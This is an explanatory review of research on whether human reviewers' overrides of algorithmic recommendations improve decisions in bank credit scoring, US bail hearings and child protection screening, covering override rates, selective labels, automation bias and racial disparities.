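# Do human overrides of AI recommendations improve decisions in regulated settings?

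## What an override is and how to tell whether it helped

In courts, child protection agencies, banks, hospitals and compliance departments, a statistical score or an AI system often recommends a decision, and a person makes the final one. The system may recommend setting cash bail for someone under arrest, refusing a loan or lowering a patient's dose. Institutions keep a person in charge partly for legal reasons and partly because they expect people to catch the system's mistakes. People catch some mistakes but also reject correct recommendations, so their involvement can make decisions better or worse overall.

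A recommendation is the decision, score or ranking that an AI system, a statistical model or a rule-based tool gives a reviewer before the reviewer decides. The reviewer is the person with authority over the decision, such as a judge, loan officer, clinician or caseworker. A reviewer can accept the recommendation, reject it, or modify it, as when a loan officer approves a loan for a smaller sum than recommended. Rejections and modifications are both overrides, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers override. An override is correct when the recommendation was wrong and the reviewer's decision is better.

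### A credit card application

A bank might score credit card applicants and set the cut-off at 700 points, so that an applicant with 680 gets a recommendation to decline. A bank employee reads the file, finds that the applicant's missed payments date from a long hospital stay, and approves the card anyway. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), a handbook for US bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, calls an approval below the cut-off a low-side override. A high-side override is a refusal above the cut-off, usually because the bank has found damaging information. If the employee had approved someone with 720 points, but with a limit of $2,000 where the system proposed $5,000, that would be a modification.

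The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also sorts overrides by their reason. An informational override is based on something the score did not include, like the hospital stay. A policy override applies management's special rule for certain applications, and an intuitional override substitutes someone's judgment for the model's score. Informational overrides probably have the best chance of improving on the score, because they rest on private information (facts that the reviewer has and the model lacks). In an intuitional override, the reviewer may only be weighing the same facts differently. A single override rate combines all three types, and it also combines the two directions. If a bank declines 14 of the 700 applicants who score above the cut-off and approves 36 of the 300 who score below it, the overall rate is 5%, but the high-side rate is 2% and the low-side rate is 12%.

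The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises US national banks, listed excessive overrides among the problems its examiners had found with credit scoring. A high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off at all, according to the FDIC's handbook chapter *Scoring and Modeling* (2024). FDIC examiners also treat few or no exceptions to lending policy as a warning sign, because the policy may be too vague to set limits. The number of overrides doesn't show whether they were right. Both agencies expect banks to judge that by tracking how the overridden accounts later perform.

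### Better than whom?

One can compare three arrangements. With the human alone, the reviewer decides without a recommendation. With the AI alone, the recommendation takes effect unchecked. With the human and AI together, the reviewer sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. A bank can compare the combination with the human alone to decide whether to give its staff the AI's score, and with the AI alone to decide whether to let staff depart from that score. The answers to these two questions can differ.

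*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares two tasks from an earlier experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for both. On the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Working with the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the combination was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. On the task of classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

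A reviewer who accepted every recommendation would score the same as the AI alone, so any gap between the human-AI combination and the AI alone comes from overrides. In the hotel task, overrides introduced four more errors per hundred answers than they corrected, while in the bird task they corrected 17 more than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. Measuring the gap between the combination and the human alone requires cases that people decided without seeing a recommendation, which override records don't include.

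### One thousand cases

Suppose an AI recommends yes or no in 1,000 cases and is right in 850. A reviewer reverses 100 of its recommendations. Because there are only two possible answers, reversing a wrong recommendation removes an error and reversing a right one adds an error.

| Wrong recommendations among the 100 reversed | Errors removed | Errors added | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
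| About 15 (reviewer picks at random) | 15 | 85 | 78% |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 83% |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 87% |

The reviewer who finds 40 wrong recommendations has done far better than chance, which would yield 15. Accuracy still drops from 85% to 83%, because more than half of the overrides have to be correct for accuracy to improve. Reaching that threshold gets harder as the AI gets better. If the AI were right in 950 cases, 100 overrides picked at random would include only five errors, and the reviewer would need to beat chance more than tenfold to improve accuracy.

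The override rate alone is almost useless for judging whether overrides helped. With 100 reversals, accuracy could end up anywhere between 75% and 95%. In a more extreme case from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow.

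So far every error has counted the same. In practice one kind of mistake usually costs more than the other. Let *q* be the share of overrides that are correct. Overriding pays when

*q* × (cost of an error removed) > (1 − *q*) × (cost of an error added).

When the errors that overrides remove and the errors they add are equally harmful, more than half of the overrides must be correct to reduce total harm. If an error removed is five times as harmful as an error added, the threshold falls to one in six. The reviewer with 40 correct overrides out of 100 would then prevent 200 units of harm and add 60, a net reduction of 140.

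How often an override must be right to improve on the recommendation depends on its direction. Suppose a default costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good customer. An employee who declines applicants above the cut-off needs to be right more than one time in six, while one who approves applicants below it needs to be right more than five times in six, because each mistake is a default. A bank that requires the same success rate for both kinds of override will misjudge at least one of them.

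Someone has to decide how much worse one error is than the other, and people will disagree, especially when one error can take away a person's liberty. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) do not choose a single figure. In their study of bail, they give a weight of 1 to releasing someone who then misses court or offends, vary the weight given to needless cash bail, and work out which weights make one arrangement better than another.

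Modifications of an amount or a dose need a different score, since they are rarely just right or wrong. The natural measure is how far the chosen amount is from the one that turns out to have been best. Suppose a tool recommends 10 mg of a drug and the right dose proves to be 7 mg. A clinician who gives 8 mg cuts the error from 3 mg to 1 mg, while one who gives 3 mg raises it to 4 mg, despite moving in the right direction. Where too much does more harm than too little, the score can weight errors above the right dose more heavily than errors below it.

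### Outcomes that nobody sees

These calculations assume that somebody knows which recommendations were wrong, but often nobody does. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared a machine-learning model with judges who decide whether to jail or release defendants. The data show whether released defendants went on to commit a crime, but not whether jailed defendants would have done so if released. Similarly, lenders can observe repayment or default only among people who receive loans. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after the 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*.

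Evidence on overrides is lopsided because a bank sees repayment outcomes only for the people it approves. If it approves someone against the score, it eventually learns whether that was a mistake. If it wrongly declines someone the score favored, it never finds out, and needless refusals can continue for years without showing up as bad loans. Outcomes are also missing when the reviewer and the score agree on a refusal, so the bank cannot know how often the score is right overall, such as 850 times out of 1,000.

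*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that missing outcomes are harder to estimate when the decision-maker has private information. Two defendants may look identical on paper, but one arrives at the hearing with an employer willing to vouch for him, and the judge releases him and jails the other. An analyst who estimates the jailed man's outcome from released defendants with the same paper record will make him look safer than he is, and the judge look harsher. Kleinberg and colleagues also had to consider aims that the prediction leaves out. A judge who cares most about violent crime may seem to make an error if the measure counts every offence alike.

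Random assignment is the strongest remedy. In the trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse, a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk score and its recommendation in a randomly chosen share of the cases and decided the rest without them. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Because the cases were assigned at random, about the same number of people in each group would behave well if released. That number is unknown, but it cancels out when the groups are compared. If the judge releases 620 well-behaved people with the score and 600 without it, then showing the score must have spared about 20 people needless bail. The researchers found no significant gain in accuracy from showing the judge the score, which came from an older points-based tool. They could only put bounds on how well the score would have done alone, since no cases were decided that way, but the bounds pointed to worse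 results than the judge's.

Analysts can use ordinary records to compare an algorithm with human reviewers at equal approval rates, provided that cases reach reviewers more or less at random. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. Outcomes are known for all 90 people the lenient judge released. The analyst has the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of them to detain, then compares the remaining 80 with the stricter judge's 80. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this method, called contraction, as heuristic and reports that studies using it found algorithms that outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. The method can test a stricter algorithm on the lenient judge's cases, but it can't evaluate releasing the ten people whom even the lenient judge kept in jail. The release rates must be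 equal because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see fewer of them reoffend, whatever the quality of the choices.

When the outcome of a case will never be known, an institution can use blind re-review, in which another person decides the case again without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's choice. This gives a second opinion, but the second reviewer may share the first's blind spots, and the file may not include what the first reviewer learned face to face.

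### Accepting too much, accepting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite failure is undue distrust, where the reviewer discards good recommendations. Experimenters tend to use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice and rejecting correct advice. When a system is accurate, a reviewer who merely complies with it can appear to have good judgment because they often agree with it.

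To tell whether an override helped, researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes: the person starts out right and the AI wrong, or the reverse, and in each case the person either keeps their answer or switches to the AI's. If the two agree from the start, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI. Most real workflows show the recommendation first and never record what the reviewer would have said without it, so researchers can't score their logs this way.

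A person who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have got a hard case wrong even without the AI. To account for this, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging educational tutoring, included a control group that saw no AI suggestions. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who saw none. This is very direct evidence of automation bias, though judging tutoring is quite different from making decisions in court. Paid online participants were more prone to the bias overall than tutors.

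In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deliberated for longer but also tended to defer more to wrong advice. The increase in deference was only a trend, and longer deliberation was associated with keeping correct first answers, so the study doesn't show that deliberating longer makes decisions worse.

Measures that reduce over-reliance on AI tend to increase under-reliance, and vice versa. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested an AI in the role of devil's advocate, which reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar tension in one of its tasks. Explanations from a large language model were associated with high agreement when the prediction was correct and the lowest rate of recovery when it was wrong, though the differences were not statistically significant. If a training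 course or new screen doubles the override rate, reviewers may have become more alert to errors or just more inclined to disagree. To tell the difference, evaluators need to count responses to right and wrong recommendations separately.

### What the experiments show on average

The best-known synthesis of the evidence, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). They did slightly worse still on that second comparison in tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), which most regulated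 decisions resemble.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). People had the final say in more than 95% of the systems, so when the AI was stronger, their overrides mostly did more harm than good. Adding explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference.

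It is uncertain how far these results apply to a court or a bank. The experiments varied greatly, many used online workers or students, and people reviewing cases on a screen had little of the private information that a caseworker picks up on a home visit. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most designs also overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. Experiments that gave such feedback showed somewhat better results for humans and AI combined, but the finding is tentative. Regulated work may not provide much more feedback, since a loan officer never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

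The overall pattern is the same with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Gains over people alone were now larger when the AI gave explanations, and when people and AI handled different parts of the work. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual numbers deserve some caution. The synthesis also leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which many of the best studies of courts and banks examine.

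Most trials treat each decision as if it were the reviewer's first, a weakness that matters particularly for studying overrides. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people change as they use a tool. A clinician may start out sceptical and later accept every recommendation, or start out attentive and later ignore alerts. Wang and Baiocchi separate the immediate effect of seeing advice for the first time from the habituation effect of having seen it many times before. The two add up to the total effect and can have opposite signs, so a tool that helps in its first week may do harm by its second year. They also define a skilling effect, which is how well people decide after the tool is removed, compared with people who never had it.

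This is a problem for trials that show the recommendation in some cases and not others, as the Wisconsin bail trial did. A judge who decides one case without the score has still seen scores in earlier ones, so the comparison group has also been exposed to AI. An earlier analysis of that trial looked for such carry-over and found none, but the test may have been too weak to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising reviewers instead of cases, so that some always see the recommendations, some never do, and the rest start or stop at staggered times. This design gives less precise estimates, and a court with only a handful of judges may not have enough to use it.

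## Judges who depart from a bail risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial, and on what conditions. In many places the judge first sees a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released. Bail is one of the better settings for studying overrides because the law gives judges a narrow aim at this stage and courts often assign cases by rota, which is close to random.

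*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool, which is much simpler than current AI models, adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new arrests. The tool recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and releasing everyone else, usually with regular check-ins. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

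The risk report that judges received also included information the tool did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and any warning from a pretrial services officer. Judges generally decided from this report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore read most of the extra information that the judges had, which is unusual.

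### Comparing each judge with the score

A judge might override because she wants to release more people than the tool's designers did, or because she thinks the tool has ranked the defendants in the wrong order. Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure how good the judges' rankings were, so they compared each judge with the score at her own release rate. If she releases 85 of every 100 defendants, they ask how many of her 85 misbehave, and how many would have misbehaved if the court had released the 85 with the lowest scores:

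effect of overrides = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate among an equal number with the lowest scores.

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A positive result means the judge's overrides led to the release of a riskier group. A judge who follows the tool's ranking but uses a different cutoff for release gets a zero, however many recommendations she overrides.

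Court records supply the first rate but not the second, because the score would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and there is no record of what they would have done if released (the selective labels problem again). The researchers get around this by using the judges' shift rota. The court runs day and night, and each case goes to whichever judge is on shift, so each judge sees about the same mix of defendants among people arrested at the same time and place.

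If one judge released every defendant below some cut-off, her results would show the misconduct rate for that whole group when free, and that rate would hold for the other judges' defendants too. Even the most lenient judges detained a few people, so the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fit a straight line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate at that point is 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the tool recommended releasing. Repeating this at other cut-offs shows how the score would have performed at every release rate in the data.

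This result depends on extending that line correctly. The extension is usually short, because at the lower scores at least one judge generally released everybody. When the researchers instead stopped the line at the most lenient judge and assumed the best or the worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the score. Without the rota, the same records would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse.

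### What the overrides did

On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the mean rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The average misconduct rates support the finding that judges did worse than chance at choosing whom to release. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people they released, against an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. The people in jail must therefore have been safer, on average, than those released. Since 83% of defendants were released, the two figures imply that roughly 9% of those jailed would have misbehaved if released, though this estimate is loose. Releasing everyone would still have raised the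 number of incidents from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to miss court.

The share of judges who do no better than chance, 69%, is also much less certain than the share who do worse than the score. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. The 69% and the 2.4 points come from the 2023 working paper. The abstract of the version Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 repeats the 90% and the 10%, but gives the share no better than random only as "most".

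The differences between judges persisted over time, so luck doesn't explain them. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point above the score's in the earlier half was, on average, about 0.7 points above it in the later half. The score was also not an unusually good tool to compare judges against. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model built from the same inputs, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

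The comparison is weakened by treating defendants who can't pay bail as people the judge chose to detain. A judge might set bail at $5,000, expecting the family to find the usual 10% deposit, but the defendant stays in jail because the family can't. Some of the damage may therefore come from jailing people who can't afford bail rather than from how the judge assessed their risk. Consistent with this, the weaker judges did particularly badly when they set money bail.

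### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best six or so. Angelova and colleagues instead put every judge who was at least 90% likely to be worse than the score into a low-skill group, and the rest into a high-skill group. The high-skill group is therefore larger than the 10% of judges who beat the score, but its overall misconduct rate was still 1.5 points lower than under the score. The low-skill group's rate was 3.5 points higher than under the score.

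The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at the same points on the risk scale, and for defendants who looked alike on the facts that the tool uses. A court administrator therefore couldn't have used override rates to tell which judges to trust, and a cap on overrides would have restrained the good judges as much as the bad ones. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training didn't predict skill either. Judges who had previously worked in the police were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with so many comparisons and so few judges, that difference could easily be due to chance.

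The two groups differed in their use of private information, meaning facts unavailable to the tool, which improved the high-skill judges' decisions and worsened the low-skill judges' decisions. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the score. The high-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

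Some of the factors that judges weighed beyond the score appear in the risk reports. Low-skill judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were easier on people charged with violence against an adult and on people with aggravating factors in their file, although both predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on demographic facts such as race.

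The groups also attached different conditions to release. Low-skill judges were 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same score. High-skill judges made more use of supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, and orders to stay away from a victim. If supervision or treatment prevents some misconduct, part of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions about whom to release.

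The researchers also looked at what happens after a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while awaiting trial. That case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and another judge had usually released the person. Even so, release rates fell by 5.4 points over the next four shifts before returning to normal. Most of the additional people detained were ones the tool recommended releasing, and misconduct among those released barely changed. Low-skill judges cut their release rate by 5.6 points, while high-skill judges didn't measurably change theirs. Each estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between the groups is suggestive at best.

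### A trial in which the judge did better than the score

The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way, since seeing the score did not improve the judge's decisions and the judge probably did better than the score alone. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, another points-based tool, which uses age and eight or so facts about criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime. A fixed formula then uses these predictions to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without a deposit.

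Having the score led the judge to agree with the tool more often, but didn't make the judge harsher or more lenient overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 cases decided without it and in 24.5% of the 948 cases decided with it. About 25% of defendants in each group got cash bail.

The two studies partly answer different questions. Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score, so the data can't show whether those judges would have done worse without it. Judges could do worse than the score when they override it and still gain nothing from seeing it, if they mostly decide as they did before. The studies do conflict on how the score alone compares with judges. It did better than most judges in one place and worse than the judge in the other.

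Much of that conflict may come from the way each study counts errors. In Wisconsin the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, far more often than the judge imposed it. Each time it did so for someone who would have behaved, the analysts counted an error, and needless cash bail is where the tool did especially badly. Angelova and colleagues remove this kind of error from the comparison by holding the release rate fixed. An invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released without bail:

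| | Cash bail imposed | Needless cash bail | Misbehaved after release without bail | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Score at its own cut-off | 36 | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| Score at the judge's rate | 25 | 16 | 11 | 27 |

The judge makes fewer errors than the score as the county uses it, but the score ranks defendants better and would make fewer errors than the judge at a higher cut-off. The first two rows are the relevant comparison for deciding whether to let judges override the tool as it stands, and the first and third rows for deciding whether judges or the score are better at spotting risk. The Wisconsin tool did poorly at its existing cut-off, but the comparison there doesn't show whether it would have done better than the judges at a higher one.

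The tools also differ. The mid-Atlantic city built its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. The Public Safety Assessment is a national tool that more than 40 counties use, and Dane County added a formula reflecting its own resources and tolerance for risk. Pretrial tools in general predict only moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, lists six with scores between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that, given one defendant who went on to misbehave and one who didn't, the tool rates the first as riskier seven times in ten. A good judge therefore has plenty of room to improve on the tool, though even a bad judge could look no worse than it.

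The number of judges also matters. Angelova and colleagues studied 62, enough to identify a minority who beat the score. The Wisconsin comparison pools the human decisions into a single record, and if a county happened to have a judge from the skilled minority, its result would look much like Dane County's. Neither study shows that judges in general are better or worse than scores.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested how a large language model would have decided the cases alone, and it too did worse than the judge. This is the only evidence on newer AI in these bail studies. Nobody in the trial saw the model's recommendations, so the result can't show how judges would respond to them.

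### What other studies of courts add

Algorithms look much better in simulations than when judges have the final say. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that their machine-learning model could have cut crime among released defendants by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, in the same data, a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than the judges did, which again suggests that judges follow their own usual practice quite inconsistently. Judges often treated high-risk people as safe when the current charge was minor, and low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious.

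Studies of courts that adopted a tool find much smaller effects. A meta-analysis in the review covers 22 such studies and finds somewhat lower incarceration and slightly less reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In a laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had a modest effect at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges show little sign of relying too heavily on them. In Virginia, where judges began seeing a risk score at sentencing in 2003, the score influenced them less over time.

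A weak tool and frequent overrides would each produce small effects, and these studies can't easily separate the two causes. Most courts still use points systems whose basic method predates machine learning. The review identifies only one criminal justice body that uses a more advanced model, Pennsylvania's parole board.

### Aims that the score leaves out

A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have a reason that no risk score measures. The defendant might lose a job if jailed, or have children at home. In that case, the release may look like a bad prediction but be a deliberate choice, and the override may be correct by the judge's own standard.

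The objection that judges may have other aims than the score is weaker for bail than for most decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. To check whether the low-skill judges were concentrating on the most serious risks, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and the results were similar. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the score. Judges might also favour certain kinds of defendant, so the researchers looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education and the severity of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the score.

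These checks would detect a judge who is lenient toward young defendants as a class, but could miss leniency toward people caring for a sick parent, unless such people cluster in one of the groups. Angelova and colleagues accept that a judge with unlawful aims would still fail the legal test, though not necessarily because of bad prediction. The reaction to an unrelated violent crime is harder to explain by a judge's aims, because a murder by a defendant in someone else's case does not make any lawful aim more important for a few shifts.

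The economist Ashesh Rambachan, whose results appear in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, reanalysed Kleinberg and colleagues' data with much weaker assumptions about what judges want. He still found that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. This figure is a minimum from a different court, so it doesn't contradict the 90%, but it shows how much of the larger figure may depend on knowing the judges' aims. Rambachan found clear gains from replacing the judges' decisions where they made systematic mistakes, but whether replacing all their decisions would help depended on how one weighs jail against crime.

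The objection is much stronger at sentencing, where judges may lawfully consider punishment and deterrence as well as the chance of reoffending. The score predicts only the last of these, so a sentence that departs from it could be right even if it leads to more reoffending. The bail results are therefore weak evidence on whether judges should follow a risk score when they sentence.

### Recommendations as cover from blame

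Judges can also aim to avoid blame, though no statute lists this as a goal. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake is public, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have behaved. A recommendation to release could affect her decision by letting her put some of the blame on the risk score.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this idea using a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether a points-based tool rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011 they also received a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so if judges cared only about the prediction, the new recommendation should not have affected their decisions.

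Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. Albright also compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it, before and after the change, and found a rise of about 40%.

The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had presumably ignored until then, so part of the rise might have come from those judges starting to use it. To estimate how often judges had already been using it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Before the reform, judges appeared to be using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the upper line. Albright also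 looked at people accused of minor offences with no risk factors, whom any judge would recognise as low risk without a tool. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

This is good evidence that recommendations move judges even when they contain no new information. The evidence that blame is the reason is less direct. Judges may have deferred to the legislature, which wrote the recommendation, or started to think of release without money bail as the normal choice. In a later abstract, Albright claims only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which is consistent with these explanations. The result also concerns leniency, so it can't show whether decisions improved.

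Recommendations seem to have a similar influence elsewhere in the justice system. In a study that Albright cites, Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that when officials miscalculated sentencing guidelines, the errors carried through into the sentences. When US immigration authorities stopped receiving recommendations to release detainees, releases fell by half, although the risk predictions changed at the same time.

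This makes override rates even harder to interpret. A judge who stops overriding may have come to trust the tool, or may feel safer agreeing with it, particularly if logging makes overriding riskier than accepting. In Kentucky, the recommendations helped shield judges from blame for releasing defendants, but a tool that often recommends cash bail could protect judges who impose it needlessly.

### Race

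Overrides can reduce a tool's racial disparities or add to them. Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk of misconduct. About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps than the tool would have. Judges who made more accurate decisions than the tool also tended to produce smaller gaps, though they did not eliminate them.

The violent-crime episodes show how an override can introduce a racial disparity. After a judge heard such a case, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The tool's recommendations did not change after these cases, so the disparity came from the judges.

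In the Kentucky reform, judges also overrode some recommendations more than others. In an earlier edition of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the new recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Most of the increase came from differences between judges, since those with more Black defendants in their caseloads were less likely to follow the recommendations. The finding is best treated as provisional because the 2025 edition omits it from the abstract and introduction.

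Individual judges may also treat people with the same score differently. Research reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges in Virginia departed from the sentencing tool's advice in ways associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Departures linked to age, marital status or employment tended towards lighter sentences. In the Wisconsin trial, by contrast, showing the score had no significant effect on accuracy in any racial group. A separate review of 21 articles found little evidence that risk tools had widened racial gaps, but it judged few of the studies to be of good quality.

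## Child protection workers who see a risk score

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, covering roughly a tenth of the country's children. No agency can visit every family, so staff use the caller's account and the agency's files to decide, often within minutes, which reports to investigate. An investigation can be intrusive and frightening for a family that has done nothing wrong, but without one a child may go on being hurt. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) calculates from California records that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

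Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a risk score to help with this decision. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates a number from 1 to 20 using county records about everyone named in a report, including earlier reports, court cases and time in jail. It is a conventional statistical model that does not use race as an input. Staff see only the highest score of any child in the household.

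The score estimates how likely a court is to remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county later dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Removal is a firmer sign of danger, but it is still a decision by the authorities, so a model trained on past removals could repeat past mistakes about whom to remove.

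*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the county turned the score into a recommendation. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, a high-risk notice replaces the number and the default is to investigate. Staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to close such a case without a visit. Since late 2018 the tool has also recommended no investigation for some low-scoring families with older children, but staff can override that without special approval. For all other families, the screen shows the score without a recommendation. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse, so the tool matters only for the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect.

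Making one kind of override harder than the other is reasonable if missing a child in danger does more harm than making a needless visit. Hotline staff had little chance to learn from their mistakes because they did not normally find out what happened to the families they dealt with.

### A software fault that showed workers the wrong score

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault was corrupting some of the scores. Live database queries sometimes returned zero instead of the correct value, such as the number of earlier reports about a family. Workers then saw the wrong score, but they could still find the correct history by opening the files.

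In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which extends their 2020 conference paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used the fault to test whether workers correct a faulty recommendation. They compared the score workers saw with the score the tool should have shown for 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months. Suppose two families should both score 16, but the fault lowers one family's score to 11. If workers simply follow the score, they will investigate that family less often than the other.

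Families with understated scores had about 70% higher odds of being investigated than families with the same correct score and no error, after allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. These investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the odds that one led to services or a reopened case were nearly three times as high as for comparable families whose scores were right.

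Fogliato and colleagues report regressions rather than separate override rates for right and wrong scores. The closest comparison they offer covers families who should have triggered the default, which was to investigate. Workers investigated about 77% of these families, at about the same rate whether or not the notice appeared, and never visited the rest.

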